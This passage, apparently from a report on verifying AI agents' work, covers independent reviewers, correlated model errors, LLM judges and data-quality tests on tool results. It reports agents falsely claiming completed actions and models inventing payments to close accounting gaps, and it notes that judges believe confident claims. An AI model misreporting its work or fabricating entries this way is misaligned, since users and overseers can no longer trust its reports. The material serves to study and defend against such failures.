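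Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, had no colleague free to help, or believed the risk was low. In the trial with planted errors, some junior nurses also deferred to a senior colleague's mistake.

Another reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person makes less effort because someone else is also responsible. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this in two experiments. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, which some did alone and others with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone.

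A 25% drop in each person's detection rate can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone catches 80% of failures, each partner would catch 60%, and the pair would catch only 84% even if their misses were independent. In Cymek's experiments, pairs did no better than people working alone.

When participants in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* tested the same three conditions and found the same loss of effort. It also reported that people with a partner were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

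Language models may not slacken for the same reasons as human reviewers, but a designer can use the same remedy. The harness can occasionally plant a known error in the work it sends for review and record whether the reviewer catches it. It must remove the planted errors before anything takes effect. These checks will soon expose a reviewer that approves everything, which counting approvals alone would not.

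### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In practice, the same errors tend to be difficult for both. Correlation measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means that one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about the other's and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. If both reviewers have miss rate m and their misses have correlation r, then

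share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the share of errors that both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra share that both miss because their misses are correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%.

| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
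|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If the first reviewer misses 20% of errors and the second independently misses 40%, then 8% get past both (0.2 × 0.4). That is lower than the 13.6% that get through when the second reviewer misses half as many errors but tends to overlook the same ones as the first.

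Independence also increases false rejections. If two reviewers each reject 5% of correct work, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block nearly 10% of it.

The correlation between two reviewers' misses depends on the kind of error and on what each reviewer can see. If two agents read the same incomplete list of payments, neither has evidence of the missing ones, so when one misses the error, the other almost always does too. Replacing the reviewer with a more capable model won't help.

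### Whether language models miss the same errors

Two models can also make the same mistake when both have all the information they need. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

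The 60% matters for any review that compares two answers, because if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent, the answers agree and the error goes undetected. This figure is different from the correlation in the formula, which concerns how often both models are wrong at the same time.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested reviewers on software. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 written specifications for three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. The model wrote a program and its own tests for each service five times. All 15 programs were correct, so the researchers evaluated the tests by running them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The researchers wrote 14 of the faults, and two other models wrote the rest.

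They then asked for more tests from GPT-5.5 and from a fresh copy of Claude that hadn't seen the first copy's conversation or tests. Some reviewers saw only the specification, and others also saw the program.

| Who wrote the tests | What the reviewer saw | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The copy of Claude that wrote the program | Everything | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of Claude | Specification only | 90.6% |
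| A fresh copy of Claude | Specification and program | 93.7% |
| A fresh copy of Claude | Specification first, program later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, program later | 85.1% |

The fresh copy that saw the specification first did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34. The builder had written correct programs, but its tests didn't cover everything the programs did. For instance, a payment service can use a key to recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The key has to belong to the user, so that it still works after a new login. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke it.

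GPT-5.5, a reviewer from another company, did no better overall than the builder's own tests and didn't beat the fresh copy of Claude on any fault. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task, and the result doesn't show that using a different model is useless. It does suggest that a fresh start matters and that using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence.

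The builder's tests and all the reviewers' tests, including those from GPT-5.5, also missed the same fault in the equipment-loan service in every run. Misses would overlap much less if they were independent. Two reviewers who each missed one fault in 15 would then both miss only one in 225.

### Reviewers that believe the agent's own account

Many developers use a language model as a judge to read the record of an agent's work and decide whether the agent succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested judges on false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's state shows that the action never happened. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has changed a flight when the booking is the same as before.

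Advani examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. He sorted the failed runs into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases. Human annotators agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer can also operate the system. This may make a false claim harder to sustain.

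Advani tested five judges, each with five kinds of prompt, and all did poorly at detecting false successes. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65, and neither did a stronger baseline that had the full specification of each task. Judges were more likely to consider a task complete when the agent made many confident claims, whatever the tool results showed.

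A much simpler program, which uses only how often distinctive words appear, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before. Its score fell to 0.69 when Advani applied it to a different kind of customer service, but returned to 0.83 with 100 examples of each class from the new setting. The program detects wording that tends to go with false success, but doesn't check whether a booking changed. Even at 0.83, it would rank about one pair in six in the wrong order. Advani recommends using such detectors to choose which runs to examine more closely.

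The judges read the agent's account of the work and had to decide whether to believe it, like a nurse who hears the dose before calculating it. A reviewer can often check more directly. For example, a reviewer with access to the booking system can look up the flight, and should do so before reading the agent's closing message.

### The second review as steps for an agent

The following procedure combines the nurse's independent calculation with the bank's separate approval.

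1. The harness starts the reviewer before any action that the designer has listed as needing one. The agent can't instruct or stop the reviewer, and the two have separate logins.
2. The reviewer receives the user's request and a list of sources it can use, but not the agent's draft, reasoning or earlier tool results.
3. The reviewer gathers evidence with its own tool calls, from a different source if there is one. It then writes down its answer, and the harness saves it.
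4. The harness shows the reviewer the draft. Code compares any numbers, dates and names in the two answers, within the limits for the task.
5. The reviewer approves the draft, or rejects it and gives the conflicting evidence. It can't edit the draft.
6. Approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. Any change requires a new review, and after two rejections the harness passes both answers to a person.

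The harness saves the reviewer's answer in the third step so that the reviewer can't quietly change it after seeing the draft. If a user later finds an error, the designer can also use the saved answer to tell whether the reviewer was wrong from the start or was right and then deferred to the draft.

A reviewer who edits the draft creates work that nobody has reviewed. Sion and April's proposal for checking software also bars reviewers from making repairs, reasoning that a reviewer who does so becomes a second builder. Their reviewers give the builder an example of the failure but keep the tests secret, so that the builder can't write a program just to pass them.

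The rejection also has to be binding. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, agents reported most of the counts that a second model had flagged as suspect, because the warning was only advice. Here the harness holds the draft until the reviewer approves it or a person decides.

A reviewer can easily commit to an answer first when the answer is a number or a date. A long report has no single correct version, so the reviewer could instead list the facts it must contain and the conditions it must meet. Sion and April propose a similar "verification contract" for software, which a person approves before anyone writes the program. It states what the builder must demonstrate and what evidence will count. In about nine out of ten runs of their experiment, reviewers who started from the specification also raised questions about what it left unclear.

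A stranger could carry out most of these steps as their author intended. Choosing a source that is independent enough is harder, because two databases with different names may draw on the same data. The designer also has to judge whether the reviewer knows the subject well enough to recognize a bad decision, because an incompetent reviewer only adds delay.

### The second agent and the 100 payments

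Suppose the company in the supplier example adds a second agent to review the March report. Before seeing the draft, the reviewer calls the payments tool, receives the same 100 payments and adds them up to €84,000. It then approves the draft, leaving the user with a wrong total that two agents have calculated. The review would have caught a mistake in the first agent's addition, but it could not catch the missing payments because it used the same source.

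If the reviewer has to use a different source, it checks the bank export. The balances and receipts show that €103,500 left the account, so the reviewer rejects the draft. The reviewer should report the conflict between the two sources and ask for an explanation of the €19,500 difference. If it instead told the first agent to make the total €103,500, the agent might invent a payment, as some models did when they closed a company's books.

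The bank export can't confirm the subtotals, so the reviewer shouldn't approve them until it has statements from the suppliers, even if the first agent corrects the total.

The €1,200 entry under supplier B is a more serious mistake if the agent can make payments. If the mistake is also in the company's books, an agent asked to pay the outstanding bills will prepare a second payment to supplier A. A checker who compares that payment with the books will approve it because the name, amount and debt all match, but one who asks supplier A for a statement will see that the money has already arrived.

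### When approval blocks correct work

A reviewer with the power to reject can also stop good work. Sion and April simulated a rule blocking any program that failed one of the reviewer's tests. Every program was correct, but with the strongest reviewer, the rule blocked 14 of 15.

A fault in the harness caused six of these blocks. It ran certain tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder traced the errors to the reviewer's tests and left its program unchanged. After the researchers ran the tests properly, the rule still blocked 8 of the 15 programs. It blocked 2 when they counted only tests that a known correct version of the program would pass, but a company building something new has no such version.

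These figures show how often the rule would block correct programs but not how often it would stop faulty ones, because the builder never produced a faulty program. The researchers also didn't test some of the main parts of their proposal. They gave reviewers the specification directly instead of a contract that a person had approved, and they didn't produce the final report, which should list what the reviewer verified and what it couldn't. It is still unknown whether such a report helps people make better decisions.

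*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of maker-checker for coding agents. One agent writes the code, and another inspects it and can reject it but not change it. A control program decides when each stage is finished. It accepts a review only if a digital fingerprint shows that the reviewer examined exactly the files the first agent submitted. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one version and delivering another.

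The team tried three setups on 20 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite collection, with a limit of 30 minutes per bug. Each of the two setups with a reviewer had one run without a score because of technical or data problems.

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed the approval process, even when the code was correct. The most common cause, in eight runs, was a mismatch in the reports or fingerprints that the agents had to submit. In six more, the process failed while it was starting up or confirming which agent was which.

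The comparison is only exploratory. The team cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing some of the results. A reviewer also uses part of the same 30 minutes, and the sample is too small to show that adding one makes a coding agent worse. More importantly, the team didn't measure how often the control program would have accepted an invalid review, so the experiment shows the safeguard's drawbacks but not how much protection it gave.

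Many of the failures occurred because the models had to copy long identifiers and fingerprints into strict forms, where a single wrong character caused a rejection. The LoopSkill paper recommends moving this work to ordinary software. The harness already has a record of which files it sent to the reviewer, so it can fill in those details and ask the model only for a decision and its reasons.

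## Data-quality tests on tool results

Data engineers build pipelines that copy data from the systems that create it, such as shop tills, and turn it into tables for other people and programs to use. The data usually arrives in batches, such as one day's sales. A large company's databases receive too many rows overnight for anyone to read them all, so the engineers leave most of the checking to programs. A data-quality test is a condition, set in advance, that a batch must meet before anything uses it. A harness can treat each tool result as a small batch and test it before the agent reads it.

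### Searching for rows that break a rule

dbt is a program that builds database tables from queries. Its tests are queries too, and each one selects the rows that break a rule. If the query finds none, the test passes. dbt Labs' *Add data tests to your DAG* describes four built-in tests, which look for missing values, repeated values, values outside a fixed list, and references to records that don't exist, such as an order from a customer who isn't in the customer table.

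Engineers can add their own tests. In one example from dbt Labs, refunds count as negative payments, so an order's payments should never total less than zero. The test selects any order with a negative total.

The uniqueness test ignores empty values, so a table of orders with no order numbers would pass. dbt Labs recommends testing the column that identifies each row for both repeated and missing values.

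Tests on individual rows also can't detect missing rows. A list with 24 payments missing still passes, and so does the empty list a job search returns when the API doesn't recognize the word "freelance". Engineers therefore also test the whole batch, for example by counting its rows.

The table applies eight common tests to the list of 100 payments in the supplier example. The limits are only illustrations.

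| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every row has the expected fields, with values of the expected type | Pass |
| Missing values | No required field is empty | Pass |
| Uniqueness | No two rows have the same payment number | Pass |
| Allowed range | Every amount is above €0 and no more than €10,000 | Pass |
| References | Every supplier in the list is in the company's supplier table | Pass |
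| Freshness | The newest payment is from the last three days of March | Pass |
| Volume | The number of payments is within three standard deviations of the monthly mean | Fail |
| Distribution | The average payment is within 10% of the average in past months | Pass |

Freshness normally means the time between the newest record and now. dbt Labs' *freshness* describes how an engineer can set dbt to warn if the newest record is more than 12 hours old and report an error after 24. One example query counts only days with more than 2,000 rows, so that a few rows from a failed delivery don't make the table look up to date. In the supplier example, March is already over, so the test compares the newest payment with the end of the month instead of the current time.

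### The missing 24 payments

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. Suppose the company made an average of 124 supplier payments a month in the past, with a standard deviation of 4. The list for March is then six standard deviations below the mean:

(100 − 124) / 4 = −6

If monthly counts followed a normal distribution exactly, a count as low as March's would occur by chance about once in a billion months. Real counts don't follow one exactly, because a supplier may switch from weekly to monthly invoices or the company may close for a week. The test shows that March is unusual, but not that payments are missing.

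The page limit gives the agent a more specific reason to suspect that the list is incomplete. The payments tool returns at most 100 entries per page, and the list has exactly 100. The agent asks for the next page and receives 24 more payments worth €19,500, which brings the total to €103,500, the amount implied by the bank balances. If the company had made only 100 payments, the second page would have been empty and the agent would have made one extra tool call.

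Either test can miss a similar error. The volume test accepts any count from 112 to 136, so it would pass a list with ten payments missing. The page-limit test works only if the harness has been given the limit. The distribution test doesn't help here because the missing payments are similar in amount to the others. The 100 returned payments average €840, while all 124 average €835.

The volume test also needs a reliable history. If the agent had collected the past counts with the same tool and read only the first page each time, every month would appear to have 100 payments, and March would look normal. The counts should come from months that someone has already reconciled with the bank. Even a correct history goes out of date if the company takes on more suppliers.

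### Wrong values that look right

Once the agent has the second page, all eight tests pass. The €1,200 payment is still wrongly listed under supplier B, but the tests don't catch this because supplier B is a real supplier and €1,200 is an ordinary amount. If the tool also returned the number of the account that received the money, a test could compare it with the account number on file for supplier B. Without that field, nothing in the list distinguishes this payment from a correct one.

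Zhang and colleagues designed the errors in their e-commerce benchmark to pass format and range tests. They based the error types on 15 studies, including Kim and colleagues' 2003 taxonomy of dirty data, which distinguishes wrong categories, wrong values and outdated records, among others. The table gives the combined results for ten models.

| Planted error | Model noticed and acted | Task completed |
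|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Neighboring category | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| Number from a neighboring range | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or thing | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Similar but wrong person or thing | 25.8% | 50.7% |

Wrong categories did the most damage, though this finding rests on only 37 of the 167 planted errors. A test for allowed values can't catch them, because the wrong category is also an allowed value. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user mostly watches videos about local football. One video mentions fan tokens that use blockchain technology, and an updated profile tool labels the user's interest as "blockchain". Only a comparison with the viewing history would show that this label is wrong.

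Some wrong values don't change the outcome. For instance, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a limit of 60. A language model judged that 87.4% of the planted errors would change the business result, but only 65.6% of the wrong numbers would. A range test that ignores how the agent will use a number can therefore flag differences that don't affect the result.

The benchmark leaves out outdated values because the models had no dated evidence for recognizing them. Freshness tests also depend on dates. If a tool returns a supplier's address without the date of its last update, the harness can't determine whether the address is old.

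Errors near the start of a workflow were more harmful than late ones. Models completed 30.9% of tasks with an early error and 39.5% with a late one, even though they noticed early errors more often than those in the middle. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the errors came late, but it supports testing each result when it arrives rather than waiting for the final answer.

### Silent failures in a library of scientific tools

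Experiments with planted errors don't show which silent failures occur in ordinary tools. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. It studied in detail 15 of these databases and the 104 tools that give agents access to them.

A language model compared each database's website, documentation, release notes and reported bugs, and listed places where an agent might receive less than the database contains. The researchers then tested each suspected failure by giving an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite specific questions that didn't ask it to look for problems. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

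Of the 91 cases, 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects an API to the agent. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 cases), followed by differences in searching, filtering or ranking (20).

The 46% rate of silent tool failure comes from test cases that covered only suspected problems, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it as typical. They also say in one place that they chose the 15 databases based on documented problems, and in another that they chose them at random. The audit is more useful for showing what kinds of failure exist than how often they occur, and a designer can ask which test would catch each kind.

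| Failure | Test that could catch it |
|---|---|
| A search of EMDB, which has over 61,000 records, returns at most 1,000 | Volume, if the harness knows the limit |
| The BiGG Models API gives no organism for a model, although the website does | Missing values |
| Expression Atlas gives the activity of a gene without a unit | Schema, if it requires a unit |
| The wrapper for BV-BRC leaves out quality scores for genomes | Schema, if its author knows that the API supplies them |
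| An agent reads a statistical score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas as a simple count | None, because the value is correct |

Rules based on past results can miss data that was never returned. The wrapper never returns the quality scores, so a program that learns from its normal output will treat a result without them as complete. Someone has to compare the wrapper with the API to discover what is missing.

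In the last failure, the agent misunderstood the score. ChIP-Atlas calculates it as −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. A label next to the number would help more than a test.

In CTIS, a European register of clinical trials, the agent mistook one page of results for the full set, as the agent in the supplier example did. Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent usually mentioned obvious faults, such as refused access, but often didn't mention that a result might be cut off. They give no rate for this observation.

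### Warnings, blocks and quarantine

A failed test can either block the pipeline or give a warning and let it continue. According to dbt Labs' *severity, error_if, and warn_if*, a single bad row causes an error by default, but engineers can set separate limits for warnings and errors. One of its examples gives a warning for more than 10 duplicates and an error for more than 1,000.

dbt Labs explains that after an error, dbt doesn't rebuild the tables that depend on the faulty one. Those tables generally keep their contents from the previous run, so a manager may see yesterday's correct sales instead of today's wrong ones. An agent working on a new question usually has no earlier answer to use instead, so if the harness blocks a result, it should also give the agent a next step to try.

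Quarantine means setting a bad batch aside so that nothing uses it until someone repairs or releases it. Unlike deletion, this preserves the evidence. A pipeline can also quarantine only the bad rows and pass on the rest, but this can create a new silent fault. If a harness removed three of the 124 payments without telling the agent, the agent would add up the other 121 and report too low a total.

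The number of bad rows may be a poor measure of how serious a problem is. One duplicate payment of €50,000 matters more than ten of €5. dbt Labs lets engineers replace the count with another calculation, such as the total value of the duplicates.

The online guide *dbt Testing Strategy* recommends raising errors for missing values, duplicates and broken references, and warnings for unusual row counts and values. This suits a pipeline, because an unusually busy day isn't a fault. But in the supplier example, the same rule would let the incomplete list through with only a warning. An agent can respond to an unusual count by requesting another page or checking the bank export, which is much less disruptive than stopping and safer than continuing.

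### Data contracts

When data is tested after delivery, its users are left to discover that something has changed. In a data contract, the producer of the data promises what it will contain. In dbt Labs' *Model contracts*, the contract defines the shape of a table, and dbt won't build a table that doesn't match. The settings in dbt Labs' *contract* include every column's name and type and may add other conditions. Even changing true and false to 1 and 0 breaks the contract, because it could disrupt other people's queries.

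Agents often use tools whose owners have made no such promise. The closest substitute is the API's published documentation, which lists the fields it should return. Panthi and Abdelfattah used such documentation to test results in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated everyday apps. On 32 tasks from the held-out part of the benchmark, their program detected the planted fault every time. The agent completed 25 tasks with the notices and 25 without them. The notices did not change the total mostly because the agent could finish the tasks despite the fault.

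A contract that covers only fields and types wouldn't have prevented the error in the supplier example, since the 100 payments had the right fields and types. The tool's owner would have to promise that every response includes the number of payments that match the request. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that tools provide machine-readable descriptions of their missing functions and ranking methods.

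### Learning rules from normal runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah's program, which attaches a notice to a suspicious result, generates its rules automatically. For their main experiments, it examined 400 tasks that had run without faults and looked for conditions that held every time. It tested each task with rules learned only from other tasks. It generated 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a language model.

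Some rules are ordinary data-quality tests, such as checking that a price is positive, that a currency is on a list, or that a start date does not come after the end date. Others compare the result with the request. For example, if an agent looks up a flight and the tool normally repeats the flight number, a different number in the answer suggests that the tool returned the wrong record. The program can also learn a fixed formula that relates two numbers.

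In an audit of individual results, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that tested only the schema had flagged 55% of silent faults and 18% of correct results. The researchers also used DeepSeek V4 Flash to compare the two methods on 80 tasks, each with a fault.

| Version | Tasks completed | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| No notices | 13 of 80 | None |
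| Schema tests only | 21 of 80 | 166 |
| Learned rules | 25 of 80 | 111 |

The schema tests achieved much of the improvement with simpler rules, and the four-task difference between them and the learned rules could easily be due to chance. But the schema tests produced one and a half times as many notices, and only 12% of those listed at least two tools the agent could use next, compared with 92% for the learned rules.

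The list of tools mattered more than the description of the fault. Agents completed 40 of 114 tasks when the notice identified the broken rule and 43 when it warned only that the result might be unreliable. In another experiment, they completed 29 of 114 tasks without a warning, 30 with a general warning on every result, and 43 when that warning also listed tools. These experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better description, which a developer still needs to repair the tool.

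The benchmark suits this kind of notice because it often provides several tools for the same job. A company with only one payments tool can't offer a substitute tool, but its notice could mention the bank export or the supplier statements.

The notices also helped only with some faults. In a simulated shop, when an order status wasn't on the allowed list, agents completed 6 of 50 tasks without notices and 20 with them. When a payment didn't match the total price of the items, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without notices. Many tasks evidently didn't depend on that payment, though an agent that reported it to a customer would still have been wrong.

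Among the faults devised by someone who hadn't seen the rules, the program caught 8 of 10 in which values had moved into the wrong fields, 1 of 9 in which one reference number replaced another, and none of 8 in which the result was cut off. The last two types of fault resemble the payment under the wrong supplier and the missing payments. The program had no rule for how many entries a list should contain, but a designer could add one.

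Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared their notices with a second model that reviewed the agent's tool calls. Across two DeepSeek models, agents completed 29 of 160 tasks on their own, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the notices. The reviewer added $9.24 to the cost of the experiment, while the notices added $0.13. The reviewer examined calls before they ran and returned a faulty result, so the comparison provides little evidence about a reviewer who checks results against another source.

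### Who writes the tests

dbt Labs recommends testing any assumption about the source data. If a company believes that customers pay in one of three ways, for instance, it should test this regularly, because a fourth way could cause errors in later calculations. The knowledge behind such tests is often divided among several people. The company's accountant may know that it never pays a supplier more than €10,000 at once, while only the developer who connected the payments tool knows that it returns 100 entries per page.

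Rules that a program learns from normal runs can include conditions that people wouldn't think to write down. But the program can't distinguish a real requirement from a coincidence. If a company paid everyone in euros during those runs, its first payment in dollars will break a learned rule. The program will also learn a fault as normal behavior if the fault was already present in those runs.

The tests need testing too. dbt Labs describes how to reverse a test so that it passes only if it finds errors in data the engineer knows is bad. A designer could similarly give the harness a list with the last 24 payments removed. If no test fails, the harness isn't ready to check the real list.

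### The first use of a tool

Panthi and Abdelfattah's program needs at least two examples to learn that a result repeats a value from the request, three to learn that a number is always positive, and four to learn a list of allowed categories. An agent that calls a tool for the first time therefore has none of these rules. Rules learned from only a few examples are also uncertain, since three positive payments don't show that the tool never returns a refund.

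A volume test has the same problem. Two earlier months with 121 and 127 payments would give a mean of 124 and a standard deviation of about 4. If they had happened to have 123 and 125 instead, the standard deviation would be only 1.4, and the test would reject an ordinary month with 118.

The first time an agent uses a tool, the harness can still test whatever the documentation and the request specify. It can check for the documented fields, compare the number of results with the page limit, and confirm that every payment is from March if the agent asked for March. For counts, it can run the extra query from the experiment by Dip and colleagues and check that the parts add up to the whole. Tests based on past results can start as warnings. After seeing how often each test fails, a person can decide which ones should block a result.

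### Running the tests in the harness

The following steps adapt the pipeline's tests to an agent.

1. Before the agent uses a tool, the designer records its fields, required values, page limit and any value that the result should repeat from the request.
2. The harness saves each result and runs the tests before the agent reads it.
3. If the number of entries equals the page limit, the harness requests further pages until it has the whole list or reaches a fixed limit on calls.
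4. If required fields are missing or the result answers a different request, the harness quarantines it. It tells the agent which test failed and which other tools or records it can use.
5. If a count or average is unusual, the harness passes on the result with a warning. The agent must consult another source before it reports a total or acts on it.
6. The harness keeps a dated record of every test. The agent mentions any unresolved failure that affects its answer.

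The sixth step differs from dbt's usual practice. According to dbt Labs, dbt can save the rows that fail a test, but each run replaces the rows saved by the previous one. If a user finds a wrong total in May, the designer needs to know which tests the March list passed at the time.

Most of these steps are code, so they produce the same result whoever runs them. Someone still has to decide which fields are essential and how unusual a count must be to be flagged.

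### Tests that fail too often

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If the program wrongly flags 1.39% of correct results and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 50 tool calls has about an even chance of receiving at least one false alarm. At the 18% rate of the schema tests, it would receive nine on average.

False notices can change what an agent does. In 114 runs without any fault, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program produced 16 notices. Agents completed 74 tasks with the program and 74 without it, but not the same 74, since they completed five tasks only with it and five only without it. Using the most pessimistic ends of their estimates, the researchers calculated that notices would do more good than harm only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault. Under their central estimates, notices did no net harm at any fault rate.

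The alarms may come from a small number of tools. The researchers also ran the program on recorded responses from 427 public APIs, without planting any faults. It flagged 0.80% of the responses, all of which came from 54 of the APIs. Some flags were correct. For example, a flight service returned an "invalid ident" error in a response marked as successful. But 62% of the broken rules concerned an unexpected field, which is often harmless because API owners frequently add fields. Allowing new fields could remove many false alarms without weakening the other tests.

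If a data-quality test fails every morning because of something the team has already accepted, people learn to ignore it, and they may ignore other failures too. Data engineers call this alert fatigue. The team can correct the data or change the test's limit. It can also delete the test, because a test that nobody acts on provides no protection.

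## Where checking depends on tacit judgment

A data engineer who raises a test's limit because the test fails too often may be unable to explain why the new limit is right. Fact checkers use the same kind of tacit judgment to decide which outside websites to believe, and accountants use it to tell a good explanation for a discrepancy from an excuse. Whether an agent can learn this judgment depends partly on why nobody has written it down.

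### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory about it. Polanyi thought diagnosis works similarly. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has practiced applying it to patients.

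Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be partly described. Researchers can study a skilled person's movements and identify some that the person couldn't describe. But he argued that these descriptions are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover how to combine them. Every instruction leaves the learner something of this sort to work out, and an instruction such as "look into anything that seems off" leaves nearly everything.

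One of the experiments Polanyi cites is closer to how a model learns. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when questioned, they picked out the wrong ones. Examples and feedback had taught them to tell the syllables apart, though they couldn't state the rule, which the psychologists had on a list. So if an expert can't state a rule, that is poor evidence that none exists.

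### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the 1970s, when he looked at how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, since someone may be keeping it secret or may not realize that another person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in the life of a society or group.

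| Kind | Example in checking | What stops an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A developer knows that the payments tool returns 100 entries per page | Nobody has told it, and one sentence would be enough |
| Somatic | A cashier feels that a banknote is too thin | It has no hands, though a machine could measure the note |
| Collective | An accountant knows how large an error the company's owners would tolerate | According to Collins, it doesn't share in the group's life |

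Collins believes people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks they can't do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that someone may one day find a way.

The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a person who lacks them. A professional who says that you just pick it up on the job could mean any of them. A designer can reasonably suspect relational knowledge first, because it is the easiest to obtain. In the supplier example, knowing the page limit would have prevented the agent's largest error, and the developer could have supplied it in a minute.

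Collins illustrates collective knowledge with a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins argues that it can't judge how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. In a check, that acceptable variation is the tolerance. A scale can weigh a loaf to the gram, but how far the weight may vary depends on what bakers and their customers will accept.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence doesn't establish that such knowledge belongs to a group, because it involves only people interacting with each other. If people acquire these standards through many individual corrections, a model might acquire them from a record of the same corrections, but the record won't be enough if people have to belong to the group to acquire them.

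### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern. Such intuition can develop only if the situation contains regular cues and the person has enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

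Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some hadn't appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed these cues with nurses at another hospital and used the findings to create a course for new nurses.

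A designer could interview a company's accountants in the same way, asking about the last wrong payment list they caught and what made them look again. This is more likely to produce a cue that a program can test than asking how they spot a bad list, which will probably get a vague answer.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, an agent that learned from its own reconciliations could invent an entry to close a gap, find a successful match in its records, and learn to do the same next time.

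Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good the evidence is. In the supplier example, the subtotals added up to the total because they came from the same incomplete list.

Professionals can also be expert at one part of their job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions where experience produces expertise and professions where it doesn't. Auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau told them that auditors who are expert with hard data, such as the amounts that customers owe, may do much worse with signs of fraud. This is one researcher's remark rather than a measurement, but differences in feedback would explain it. Auditors find out fairly soon whether a customer paid, but may never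 hear about a fraud they missed.

### Professional skepticism

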